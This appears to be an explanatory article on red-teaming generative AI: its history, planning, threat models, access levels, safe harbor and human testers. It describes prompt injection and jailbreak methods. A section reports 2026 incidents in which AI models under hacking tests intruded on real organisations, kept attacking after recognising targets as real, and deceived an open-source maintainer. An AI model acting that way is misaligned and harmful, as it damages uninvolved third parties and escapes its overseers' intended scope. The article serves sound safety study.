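# Red-teaming of generative AI: how testers search for failures and how one flaw spreads to downstream applications

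## What red-teaming is and how it differs from standard testing

Red-teaming is an authorised attempt to make a system fail by acting as an adversary would, so that its owner can fix the flaws it reveals. Armies practised it before computers existed, security engineers adopted it for networks and buildings, and developers of generative AI (software that produces text, images, audio or computer code on request) now use it to look for dangerous behaviour in their products. Testers might try to get instructions for a crime out of a chatbot, make an email assistant leak its user's messages, or find out how a model answers someone in distress.

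The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, defines a *red team* in its glossary as a group "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack" on an organisation. Under this definition, the group aims to help the defenders improve security by demonstrating what a successful attack would do and what works against one.

### From war games to language models

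*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colours in "red team" and "blue team" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussian forces and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, a think tank, ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union and a blue team the United States. In the 1980s the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, applied the idea to computers by having independent evaluators probe classified systems as an attacker would.

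Eligible Receiver 97, the exercise that alarmed Washington, took place in June 1997. Martelle (2018), in *Eligible Receiver 97*, reconstructs it from declassified papers. An NSA red team played North Korean, Iranian and Cuban forces trying to push the United States into changing its policies towards those countries. The team used off-the-shelf equipment and tools commonly available on the internet. The scenario ran from attacks on civilian infrastructure and military command systems to physical assaults, including the hijacking of a ship. According to Security Magazine, the attacks on the power grids and 911 emergency systems of eight cities were a tabletop scenario, but the intrusion into US Pacific Command's computers was real.

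Keith Abernethy, the red team's chief targeting officer, said afterwards that the defenders were on the run by the third day and that his side had used only about 30% of what it could have. The exercise also showed that officers had difficulty telling ordinary crime from a directed attack, so they could not easily decide whether the military or law enforcement should respond. An inventory of weak passwords would not have revealed this problem. In December 1998 the Defense Department set up its first joint cyber command, a forerunner of US Cyber Command.

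AI developers took red-teaming from cybersecurity. Microsoft established an AI red team in 2018, at first to look for conventional security holes and ways to evade older machine-learning systems. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team had run more than 80 operations covering over 100 products by October 2024. Majumdar and colleagues recall that when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term "red-teaming" unless they had come from the military or security.

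### Scan, penetration test and red-team exercise

Security professionals distinguish three kinds of assessment that outsiders often confuse. *Getting the best value out of security assessments* (Zdrnja, 2019) separates them by goal and scope. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* also distinguishes tests by who in the organisation knows they are under way.

| | Goal | Scope | What the defenders usually know |
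|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scan | List known flaws, missing patches and misconfigurations | The organisation's systems, checked by automated tools at regular intervals | Everything, since they often run the scan themselves |
| Penetration test | Find and verify as many vulnerabilities as possible | A defined target, such as one web application or one network | That the test is happening; they may help the testers |
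| Red-team exercise | Reach one final goal | Almost any means within agreed limits, including deceiving staff | Little or nothing; senior management has given permission |

A scanner checks systems against a catalogue of known problems, so it misses errors of logic. Zdrnja gives the example of an internet bank that accepts a transfer of minus 100 euros, so that the payer receives the money. No patch is missing, and a person has to notice that the transaction makes no sense. Penetration testers look for such errors. They typically have only 5 to 15 working days, so Zdrnja advises clients to remove obstacles that would slow testers down, for instance by providing a version of a mobile app without scrambled code.

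A red team gives up that thoroughness because it needs only one route to its goal, and it may leave a dozen other vulnerabilities unreported. NIST makes the same point about covert tests, which management authorises without telling the technical staff. These tests examine how much damage an intruder could do, and the testers normally get in through the most basic vulnerabilities. In exchange, the organisation learns whether its own people notice an attack and how they respond. The federal catalogue of security controls, as reproduced by ATO Pathways, likewise describes red-team exercises as extending penetration testing to an organisation's ability to defend itself. A penetration test can also be covert, since secrecy is a separate choice from technique, but stealth is slow and expensive.

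By this vocabulary, much of what AI companies call red-teaming is closer to an open penetration test. The developer knows about the test, provides access and wants the testers to find as many failures as they can. Often there is no team of defenders to surprise. Majumdar and colleagues describe collaboration with the developer as typical in their working definition of AI red-teaming.

### Language models and the attacks on them

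A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and calculates how likely each word or word fragment in its vocabulary is to come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on numerical settings, often billions of them, which the developer's training procedure adjusts to fit a huge body of text. Testers cannot find out what the model will do just by reading the code, because programmers write the training procedure but not the rules by which the finished model answers a question.

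Few companies train such a model from scratch. Most take a general model built by someone else, the upstream model, and turn it into a downstream application, such as a customer-service bot or a tool that summarises patient records. They can do this by writing standing instructions and ordinary software around the model, or by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular use. Flaws in the upstream model may carry over, so one weakness can appear in many products.

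Safeguards are anything developers add to stop harmful behaviour. Safety training makes the model decline certain requests, filters inspect its inputs and outputs, and permissions limit what it can access. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent, and the person typing it usually wants that output. Prompt injection is an instruction that a model follows against the intent of its operator, the company or person who deployed it. In an indirect injection, somebody hides the instruction in content that the model reads, such as a web page or a document, and the user may well be the victim.

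Bullwinkel and colleagues illustrate indirect prompt injection with an assistant that summarises email. A scammer sends a message containing a hidden instruction to display a malicious link. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the model follows the hidden instruction and includes the link in its summary, where it seems to come from the assistant. The attack is possible because the model receives the operator's rules, the user's request and the scammer's email all as text, and language models often fail to distinguish instructions from other content.

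A failure can do more harm in an agent, which is a model connected to tools it can use to act, such as email, a browser or a code interpreter. A summariser that follows a hidden instruction shows its user a bad link, while an agent with permission to send mail could forward the whole inbox.

### The average case and the worst case

Standard testing measures how often a system does what it should on a set of cases fixed in advance. For language models, developers usually use benchmarks, which are sets of prompts with a scoring rule that yields a percentage. Because every model gets the same prompts, the percentages are comparable, and a developer can run the benchmark again after each update. The score describes average behaviour on those prompts. How well it reflects behaviour in use depends on how closely the prompts resemble what users will type.

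A test set drawn at random from a population of inputs estimates a system's average probability of failure over that population. A red team instead searches for inputs that are likely to cause failures with bad consequences, including inputs so unusual that the population hardly contains them. It also chooses each attempt based on the results of previous ones, whereas the cases in a test set are all fixed before the system answers any of them.

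A good average score can hide many failures. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 uses and developers try 1,000 random prompts that resemble real use, the chance that it never appears is (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000, or about 90%. The developers would most likely record a perfect score. If a million users then make ten requests each, the product handles ten million requests, and the expected number of failures is 1,000. How much that matters depends on the failure, since leaking 1,000 medical files would be far more serious than writing 1,000 clumsy sentences.

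Those figures hold only if users come across the failure by chance. Attackers look for it deliberately. An attacker who finds an input that triggers it reliably can repeat that input as often as they like and share it with others, so the rate of one in 10,000 no longer describes how often attackers cause the failure.

The distribution of rare failures also matters. One system might always fail on a particular kind of request that makes up one in every 10,000, while another might have a one-in-10,000 chance of failing on any request. The two would look alike on a benchmark. A skilled tester has a real advantage over random sampling with the first system, because they can search for the kind of request that fails, but almost none with the second, where finding the failure takes repeated attempts. Real models presumably lie somewhere between the two, so red teams need to repeat attempts as well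 as invent new ones.

Microsoft's testers found a flaw by adapting their approach to a model that accepts images and text. They tried a range of techniques to make it help with illegal activities. The model usually refused typed requests but often complied when the instruction appeared as writing inside an image. It would have scored well on a benchmark of typed requests, and that score would have accurately reflected how it handled them but missed the flaw with images.

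Benchmarks are also limited to harms that someone has already defined, as Bullwinkel and colleagues stress. When models became more persuasive, no dataset existed to test what a fraudster might do with that ability. The Microsoft team therefore connected a language model to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software and got it to accept the goal of talking a person into a scam, to show that the whole operation could run automatically. Such work takes far more human effort than running a benchmark, and its results are hard to compare between models, but it can supply test cases for new benchmarks.

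*Reality Check* (2025), a paper on evaluating AI's effects outside the laboratory, recommends repeated red-teaming to catch updates that reintroduce old vulnerabilities. It also recommends field tests with ordinary users to see whether the weaknesses that attackers exploit appear in normal use. These field tests are needed because red-teaming can show that a failure is possible but provides little evidence of how often it will happen.

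### What changes when the target is a model

Bullwinkel and colleagues observe that a tester who finds a prompt that makes a generative AI model give a harmful answer often cannot reproduce the failure, explain it or say how serious it is. A security tester who finds a flaw in ordinary software can usually do all three.

The same prompt can bring a refusal one time and compliance the next, because the software normally picks among probable continuations with some randomness. Testers therefore have to repeat a prompt to estimate how often it produces a failure. When the Microsoft team examined an image generator for gender bias, it wrote prompts that mentioned, for example, a secretary and a boss without giving their sex, sent each prompt 50 times, and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. Repeating the prompts let the team look for a pattern, since one picture of a male boss would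 not have been evidence of bias.

Red-teaming also requires deciding what counts as a failure. A stolen password clearly does, but reviewers can disagree about whether an image reinforces a stereotype or whether a reply to a grieving user was cold, unwise or acceptable. Without shared guidelines, two testers could file opposite reports on the same conversation. Microsoft's team tested chatbots with simulated users in distress, and it was still working with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for telling acceptable answers from risky ones.

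The example of the distressed user also shows that a model can cause harm without an attacker, since someone can ask for comfort and get dangerous advice without bypassing any safeguards. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful output is probably worse when an innocent user triggers it than when an attacker extracts the same words, and they complain that most safety research assumes an attacker. Their team plays ordinary users as well as hostile ones, which stretches the idea of acting as an adversary but seems worthwhile for a product with millions of users.

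The hardest part of red-teaming a model is explaining why it failed. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that common software vulnerabilities tend to come from isolated mistakes, such as failing to check an input, and that a small code change often fixes them. Testers can seldom trace a model's failure to a single mistake like this. They can see the input and the output, but research into the calculations between them still has many open problems. This makes failures harder to fix. Researchers have known for more than a decade that slight changes to a picture can make an image classifier mislabel it, but they have made little progress in preventing this.

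Jonathan Spring and Divjot Singh Bawa, writing for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), think that people exaggerate these differences. In *AI Red Teaming*, they show that ordinary software has long been able to kill people, behave erratically and respond very differently to tiny changes in input. They cite the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software flaws led to several deaths in 1986. The fault was a race condition, an error that appears only when operations happen in the wrong order, so it came and went unpredictably and was hard to trace to particular lines of code. They also cite a flaw in the web server NGINX that could give an attacker total control of a machine if one or a few bytes of the input changed.

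The argument refutes the idea that unpredictability began with language models, but it is weaker elsewhere. Spring and Bawa support their claim that all software is "fundamentally probabilistic" with Rice's theorem, which shows that no general method can decide non-trivial questions about what arbitrary programs will do. That theorem concerns the limits of proof, not chance. Their examples also don't address the problem of judging what counts as a failure, because a death from radiotherapy is clearly a failure without a policy document to define it. The difference in repair is one of degree, since flaws that resist patching are common in AI and exceptional in ordinary software. Sinha and colleagues themselves name some conventional examples, including Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors that the industry contains with partial fixes and layers of defence.

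### A disputed word

Specialists agree on most of these facts but disagree about what counts as red-teaming. Spring and Bawa define AI red-teaming as "the third-party safety and security evaluation of AI systems". They treat it as part of the testing, evaluation, verification and validation of AI, which they in turn treat as part of established software testing. Their practical advice is sound, since an organisation with a working process for software should extend it to AI rather than pay for a separate one. But the definition is strange because it doesn't mention an adversary, and "third-party", read literally, would exclude Microsoft's in-house team, one of the most experienced in the field.

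CSET, a research centre for technology and security policy at Georgetown University, objects to using "red-teaming" to mean only prompting a model. It was writing soon after a public contest in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker conference, where thousands of people signed up to try to get eight language models to misbehave, for instance to give a wrong answer to a sum with confidence. CSET reports that some experts consider such prompting closer to boundary or stress testing, in which engineers push software to the edge of its normal operating range, than to an attack. The narrow meaning leaves out theft of the model, tampering with its training data and attacks on systems that take no written input. CSET wants to restore the term's security meaning, and it agrees with CISA that red-teaming is one phase of a larger testing process.

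Some people use "red-teaming" to mean any organised search for bad output. Majumdar and colleagues' working definition is "structured testing to identify flaws and vulnerabilities in AI systems", which would also cover much standard testing. They criticise current practice because it starts only once the product exists, whereas a red team in the older military sense would have questioned the plan, including whether the task needed AI at all. Usage also varies with people's jobs. In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red-teaming practices in organisations, staff at outsourcing firms described simulating adversaries to detect technical risks, while five other participants emphasised finding harmful content before release.

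Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red-teaming should be treated as a specialised branch of cyber red-teaming. They compare 99 papers on AI red-teaming with 69 on cyber red-teaming. None of the cyber papers reported an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported the planning, scanning or vulnerability analysis that are part of a conventional exercise. Published research may not reflect what companies do, but the comparison suggests that each community leaves out the part of the system that the other tests. Opponents reply that AI is fundamentally different from software, and that imposing the structures of cybersecurity now would hold back a young field. Sinha and colleagues answer that attackers take the easiest route, whether it runs through the AI component or the rest of the system.

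Microsoft's cases support both the security camp and those who use the word more broadly. In one operation, the team found that a video-processing AI service relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used media component, and that an attacker could use a specially made video file to reach the service's internal resources. Testers would not have found this flaw by prompting the model. But a search for security flaws would not have shown them how a chatbot answers a user who talks of self-harm.

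CSET warns that a legal requirement for red-teaming would be wide open to interpretation without a shared definition. A company's announcement that it has red-teamed a model is just as vague, because that could mean an afternoon of typed prompts or months of attacks on the whole product. To tell which, a reader needs to know what the testers attacked, which methods they could use and what sort of attacker they were imitating. Careful testers write this down before they begin.

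## Planning an exercise: threat model, access and rules of engagement

A red-team exercise starts with an agreement between the testers and the host, the organisation whose system they will attack. The two sides decide what the testers may attack, whom they will imitate, how much of the system they may see and when they must stop. These decisions limit what the exercise can find. Testers who may only type into a chat window will learn little about the payment software behind it.

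### The order of work

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a software security nonprofit, divides an exercise into eight phases in its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026): planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, summarised each phase of the draft that OWASP released for public comment in July.

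During planning, the host and the testers define their objectives, find people with the right skills and set the rules of engagement, the agreed limits of the exercise. They also need a first version of the threat model, which describes who the attacker is and what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Guides differ on when to write it. In OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, testers study the system before they identify threats to it. Teams can reasonably start with a rough threat model and revise it as they learn more.

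Reconnaissance means gathering information about the target's design, behaviour and defences. NeuralTrust notes that testers may be able to infer a product's model family from the way it refuses unsafe requests. They can then look up known weaknesses in that family. Next they map every point where somebody could reach or influence the system. The map shows where outside data enters a component that acts on it, and which safeguards stand in between. CSET (2025), reporting on its workshop on AI testing, warns that most exercises examine a single model in isolation. An app might exchange data with a search engine or a weather service, and testers who attack only the model will miss failures that arise from those exchanges.

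In the exploitation phase, testers carry out attacks such as jailbreaks, prompt injection, tampering with training data or reference documents, copying the model, and hiding instructions in images or audio. In the red-teaming guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI), testers start with attack scenarios, then test individual prompts, then attack the entire system. That order saves effort because single prompts are quick to try and the results help testers choose which slower attacks to run. Even when a single prompt succeeds, a filter elsewhere in the product may catch the output.

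Testers then check whether a successful attack lasts. An attack that ends with the chat session is a smaller problem than one that leaves a false entry in an agent's long-term memory that affects later conversations. They also check whether an attacker could then trigger actions that the system should not allow. To assess impact, they work out what data the attack exposed and how far the damage could spread, and they rate its severity on a consistent scale. The report has to give executives, engineers and compliance staff the information each needs, with scores that other people can reproduce.

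Remediation includes detection and further testing as well as repair. In the draft manual, testers pair each confirmed attack with a way of detecting it, and developers add the attack to the automatic tests they run on new versions. A retest needs many attempts because a model's answers vary. Suppose an attack worked one time in ten before the developers changed the system and fails ten times in a row afterwards. If the change had no effect and the attempts were independent, ten straight failures would still occur about 35% of the time (0.9^10). It takes 44 consecutive failures to bring that figure below 1%. If the plan doesn't reserve time for the retest, testers will probably make too few attempts.

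Anyone who has commissioned a penetration test will recognise most of this sequence. The manual's first full version dates from October 2026, so there has been little time to learn whether teams that follow it find more flaws than others.

### A threat model for a shop's assistant

An imaginary online shop has an assistant that answers customers in a chat window, using a model the shop rents from another company. The assistant can read the returns policy, look up the logged-in customer's orders, accept photos of damaged goods and pay refunds of up to £50 without an employee's approval. A threat model for the assistant could look like this.

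| Element | Threat model |
|---|---|
| Attacker | A fraudster who works alone, has a few evenings to spare and knows nothing about machine learning |
| Goal | Refunds for goods that arrived intact, or other customers' names and addresses for use in later scams |
| Knowledge | The public returns policy and whatever the assistant gives away in conversation, but not the name of the upstream model or the shop's standing instructions |
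| Means | Five customer accounts, typed messages and uploaded photos; no help from employees, no break-in to the shop's servers and no influence over the model's training |
| Assets | The shop's money and its customers' order records |
| Success | The payment system records a refund that the returns policy forbids, or a reply contains a detail from another customer's account |

The definition of success refers to the payment system because a language model can write that it has issued a refund when no money has moved. A false confirmation is worth reporting as a separate failure, since the customer will expect the money, but the fraudster has gained nothing. A model can also invent addresses, so an address in a reply does not prove a leak. To detect real leaks, testers can add fictitious customers with unmistakable details to a copy of the database. If one of those details appears in a reply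 to somebody else, the assistant has leaked a record without harming a real customer.

The attacker's resources affect how seriously the shop should take a result. Suppose a trick works once in 50 attempts. If nothing limits the number of attempts, a fraudster who makes 500 can expect ten refunds, worth up to £500. If the shop blocks an account after ten rejected claims, a fraudster with five accounts gets only about 50 attempts and can expect one refund. The success rate is the same in both cases, so testers who report only that rate leave out the expected loss, which matters most to the shop.

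Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red teams often leave their threat models implicit or ignore easier ways to reach the same end. Critics have made this objection to jailbreak research, where a tester may work hard to extract text that a web search would find. In the shop's case, the fraudster could tell the same lie to an employee on the phone. If employees approve every claim under £50 without checking, fooling the assistant gives the fraudster little beyond speed and convenience, and the shop should probably fix its refund rules first.

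As a remedy, they propose building profiles of attackers from evidence, such as reports of real attacks and records of how people use the system, and updating them often. The shop could start with its own history of false claims. This evidence will be of little help in predicting attacks that no one has tried yet, and Sinha and colleagues accept speculative threat models for finding new techniques as long as testers keep them realistic. They recommend choosing targets by considering both the potential damage and the likelihood of an attack.

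No single threat model covers every danger to the shop. This one leaves out a dishonest employee, a stranger who plants an instruction in a product review so that the assistant misleads the next shopper who asks about the product, and a customer who means no harm but receives unsafe advice about a faulty heater. The testers need a separate threat model for each case they include, and the report should name the cases they omit.

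CSET also suggests making the task manageable by closely restricting what a model may do, instead of listing everything it must not do. This would suit the shop well because the assistant has only a handful of legitimate tasks. Testers could count any action outside them as a failure without predicting each kind of misuse. A general chatbot has no comparably short list of permitted uses.

### What testers can see

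Testers also need to agree on their level of access. With *white-box* access they can inspect the model itself, including the numerical settings that determine its output, and often its design and training data as well. With *black-box* access they can send inputs and observe outputs, as a customer would. With *no-box* access they cannot use the model at all, and have to work from public information or a similar model they can obtain. Many exercises fall in between, for instance when the host shows testers the standing instructions but not the model's settings.

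White-box access allows the most thorough search. Testers can calculate how small changes to an input would alter the probability of a particular answer, and use the result to choose their next attempt. They can also measure activity inside the model, or train it further to see how easily its safety training can be undone. These methods can expose weaknesses that would take an enormous number of ordinary prompts to find. But they don't show whether an outsider would find the same weakness, and access to the model's billions of numbers doesn't by itself explain why it failed. A team with complete access to the model may also know nothing about the software around it.

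White-box testing is also the realistic choice for a model that anyone can download. Sinha and colleagues point out that developers of such models must expect attackers to have full access, and cannot fix copies people already have.

Black-box testing shows what an ordinary user could achieve against the product with its filters and limits in place, so it is the natural way to imitate the shop's fraudster. When an attack fails, however, testers may be unable to tell whether the model refused, a filter blocked the attempt or they were unlucky. The provider might also change the model during the exercise without telling them. If testers find no flaws, the system may be strong, or they may not have searched for long enough.

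A no-box exercise shows what an attacker could prepare without touching the target and so without alerting its owner. The shop might discover, for example, that a job advertisement names the upstream model, which would let a fraudster practise on another product built with it. An attack made for one model sometimes works on another, but no-box testers cannot confirm that an attack works on the target, because that requires trying it there.

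Testers' access need not match what the attacker in the threat model knows. Professional testers have days or weeks, while attackers can take as long as they like, so a host may share internal details to save time. The testers can then repeat their best attacks through the public chat window to learn which ones an outsider could carry out.

Hosts must also decide whether to leave the safeguards on. For exercises meant to test safeguards, CSET proposes including an unguarded version of the model as a comparison. Three successful attacks in a hundred would be a good result if 60 succeeded against the unguarded version, but a poor one if only four did. Testers also remove safeguards to measure the most a model can do. The model is then more dangerous than the product customers receive, and the testers have to contain it themselves.

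### Duties of the host and the testers

Conventional security teams have made such arrangements for decades. This is one reason Sinha and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, want AI red-teaming to join cyber red-teaming. Their comparison, which rests on an earlier systematic review, included 99 AI papers, none of which reported this stage of the work. Readers can't judge what the results cover without knowing what the testers agreed with the host.

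Sinha and colleagues assign duties to both the host and the testers. The host sets out the scope, the attackers of most concern and the form in which it wants the results, such as a report or a demonstration. The testers contribute their experience, put the host's goals first and keep to the threat model and the agreed limits. The host should grant reasonable legal protection to testers who act in good faith, publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities, which the testers follow, and let testers publish their findings after a grace period. The two sides agree in advance who will handle coordinated disclosure, which means reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it before anyone makes it public.

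The arrangement makes each side accountable to the other. Testers must demonstrate a flaw and describe its risk fairly, and the host cannot ignore the report because it has agreed to help develop a fix.

Some people think AI needs its own institutions, such as separate centres to coordinate the disclosure of AI vulnerabilities and separate bug bounties (schemes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws) with different rules and expectations. Sinha and colleagues reply that cybersecurity has already expanded to cover the internet, cloud computing and networked household devices, and that extending existing institutions will be cheaper and faster than building new ones. They add that components that are safe individually can be vulnerable in combination, so a team that looks only for AI problems would miss some flaws.

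That last point is their strongest, and the shop illustrates it. A model that can sometimes be tricked and a payment system that accepts every instruction from the assistant might each pass a separate review, yet together they allow fraud. The opponents have a better case on disclosure, because a security centre may have no procedure for a report that a chatbot gives bad advice to people in distress. Their case is much weaker on planning, since a written scope and a named attacker would be useful to either kind of institution.

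### Rules of engagement and safe harbor

Rules of engagement turn the plan into instructions for testers. The shop's rules might confine all attacks to a copy of its system with fictitious customers and a payment system that moves no money. They would set testing hours and a maximum number of messages per minute. If real customer data appeared, the testers would have to stop, keep no copy and call a named employee. The rules would also specify who can halt the exercise and who will see the report.

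The signed agreement matters legally because many of the testers' actions, such as entering another person's account, could be crimes without permission. A host can give permission only for what it controls. In this example, the shop rents its model from a provider, which might suspend the shop's account after a burst of hostile messages, so the testers would also need the provider's consent. They would need to avoid the delivery company's tracking system, even if the assistant has access to it.

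Independent researchers often have no host organization to authorize their tests in writing. They test a public product through an ordinary account, perhaps because they suspect its developer has overlooked a danger. The developer's terms may forbid attempts to get around safeguards, and its abuse filters cannot easily distinguish a researcher from a criminal who types the same prompt. A researcher could lose the account midway through a study or be sued after publishing it.

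In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbor" for AI red-teaming. They asked major AI developers for a legal commitment not to take legal action against researchers who test in good faith, and a technical commitment to protect their accounts from suspension. Some developers already ran programmes that gave selected researchers access, but Longpre and colleagues considered these an inadequate substitute because the programmes were not independent of the companies' interests.

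Developers have reason to worry that criminals would claim to be researchers. A safe harbor can address this by making protection depend on conduct rather than job title, so that researchers keep it only if they avoid harming real users and report their findings responsibly. Even then, a developer can waive only its own legal claims, not those of a third party whose data leaks, and it cannot bind a public prosecutor.

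Change seems to have been slow. In September 2025 Sinha and colleagues wrote that leading model providers' usage policies often didn't protect good-faith security research, although they cited earlier work for this and did not survey the policies again. They name bug bounties and research exemptions as ways to provide that protection. A bounty is narrower than an exemption if it covers only listed types of flaw, which might leave out research on harmful medical advice.

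### When the model plays the attacker

In the summer of 2026, several organisations found that their tests of how well models could hack had reached companies and people who had never agreed to take part. The model was the attacker in these tests, rather than the target as in the exercises described above. Testers usually gave it a capture-the-flag challenge, in which it had to retrieve secret information from a machine belonging to a fictional organisation.

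Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a review that the company began after its competitor OpenAI disclosed that models under test had reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic examined 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access. In six runs, Claude gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. All six involved a test environment supplied by Irregular, an outside contractor.

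The worst damage came from four runs against the same organisation, in which Claude extracted credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run it published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used that company's credentials to get further into its infrastructure. In the sixth run it compromised an application belonging to a third organisation. The earliest incidents dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed nothing.

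Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Neither side knew, and nobody had checked that the machines matched the description. The prompt also lacked a basic rule of engagement, a limit on where Claude could look for the secret. Anthropic now thinks Claude would probably not have gone online if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope.

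Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. That is plausible for much of what happened, since Claude had been told to attack and had false information about its surroundings, but it fits the four most damaging runs less well. In all four, Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models involved, eventually acknowledged in its written reasoning that the system was real and still continued the attack. Claude Mythos 5 considered that its actions might be real, then concluded again that it was in a simulation. An unreleased research model stopped after concluding that its target was real. Anthropic sees a possible improvement from older to newer models but warns against reading much into three uncontrolled cases.

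A human tester who is unsure whether a target is in scope can stop and call the host. A model doing the testing needs an equivalent, such as an instruction to stop when the scope is unclear and a way to reach a person. It also needs technical barriers that work even if it fails to follow the instruction.

Irregular was also involved in the Meta and Google cases. According to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta said that a misconfiguration by the contractor had given one of Meta's models internet access during a test and that the model had exploited a vulnerability in a third-party service. One of Mann's unnamed sources in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* said that the model had also changed the affected company's internal systems. If so, the consequences went further than Meta's statement suggests, but the claim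 rests on one person.

Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test in May. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, notes that it reportedly retrieved no information from them. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that Gemini stopped after identifying the companies as real. Google's security team contacted those affected and worked with Irregular on changes to its testing. Sabin also cites a person familiar with the matter who said that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so each side had different expectations of how the tests would run. Planning is supposed to settle these procedures and safeguards before testing begins.

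A source told Semafor that Irregular now keeps every model it tests offline and will not reconnect them until it finds a new way to contain them (*Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers*, 2026). Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Semafor that keeping a test offline was among "basic control measures". Matt Fredrikson, who runs the testing company Gray Swan, suspected that even testers who follow existing best practices need new ones. The failures at Irregular support Mittelsteadt's view, since an old-fashioned check of the network connection could have caught the problem.

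Fredrikson's view fits what happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. Its testers gave models internet access so that they could download the tools they needed. They also disabled the developers' filters against hacking to measure the most the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations.

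Most of these actions were part of one sustained effort by an agent running on Mythos 5 to get malicious code into a public open-source project and deceive its maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused real-world harm, although some had limited effects. It admits that in several cases the outcome depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

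OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the 19 actions, both in a single run. Mythos 5 took the other 17, in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. That share is not a reliable estimate of the model's usual rate of misconduct. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages with instructions for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. In some runs, a faulty prompt also gave the agent the impression that it could not solve the task without leaving the intended scope. The faulty prompt doesn't fully explain the behavior, because agents acted similarly in some runs where they had the information they needed.

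The institute's testers had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit their use of the internet. The testers had not been sure that models with safety training needed such instructions. They had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and did not reconsider it soon enough. In the threat model for this kind of test, testers have to treat the AI model itself as a possible attacker of the outside world, and they have to revise the threat model when a more capable AI model arrives.

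AISI noticed the problem on 28 July, three days after the first of these actions, when its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system. Staff ended all the runs within an hour. AISI is now building narrower network controls for hacking tests and will require a justification for any internet access. It is also adding monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions during a run, and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. Anthropic stopped its hacking evaluations on 23 July, the day its review found the first suspect transcripts. It has promised wider monitoring of test transcripts and stricter checks on contractors. Both organisations have asked METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, for an outside review.

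None of these measures binds other testers. Anthropic and AISI published their own accounts, while Meta and Google confirmed their incidents after journalists reported them. Irregular says it notified the developers involved in late July, about seven weeks before Google's confirmation on 18 September. In an August letter about the Meta case, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and a duty to disclose such incidents.

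## Human testers: specialists, crowds and public contests

Two teams with the same threat model and access can return with different findings, because much depends on what each tester thinks to try. The main ways developers find testers are to employ a team, invite outside experts, pay a crowd of temporary workers, or hold a contest that anyone can enter. Programs can also generate attacks, but people still have to decide what those programs should look for.

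### What people add to a fixed test

Human testers think of harms that the researchers did not list. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) asked reviewers to sort attacks on Anthropic's models under 20 topic labels, and the reviewers often chose "Other". The attackers had received only a short list of example topics. Some of their attacks surprised the researchers, including a small group about cruelty to animals and another that used subtle means to get the model to produce misinformation.

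Testers also react to how a conversation is going. NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming* draws on a study by Nanna Inie, Jonathan Stray and Leon Derczynski, based on interviews with dozens of people who attack language models for work or for fun. The study lists 35 techniques, from disguising the wording of a request to placing it in a fictional world. An experienced tester who senses that the model is about to refuse may back off or open a new chat. If the model seems close to complying, the tester keeps pressing with small variations.

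Knowledge of a field helps testers invent attacks and judge the answers. Some of Anthropic's testers asked for instructions for making bombs or illegal drugs, but Ganguli and colleagues could not tell whether those testers knew enough chemistry to assess the answers. Most people would mistake a fluent but useless recipe for a successful attack.

Language and culture matter too, because a tester has to know a country's stereotypes to notice when a model repeats them. In late 2024 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and Humane Intelligence, an American nonprofit, held a contest for the Asia-Pacific region. According to Singapore AISI's *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025), more than 350 people in nine countries tested four language models for stereotypes, in English and in regional languages. The University of Tokyo's *Event Report* (2024) says the contest was held because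 most red-teaming until then had concentrated on the West. Translating English prompts would not have closed that gap, because they would still be about stereotypes that English speakers know.

### In-house teams and invited experts

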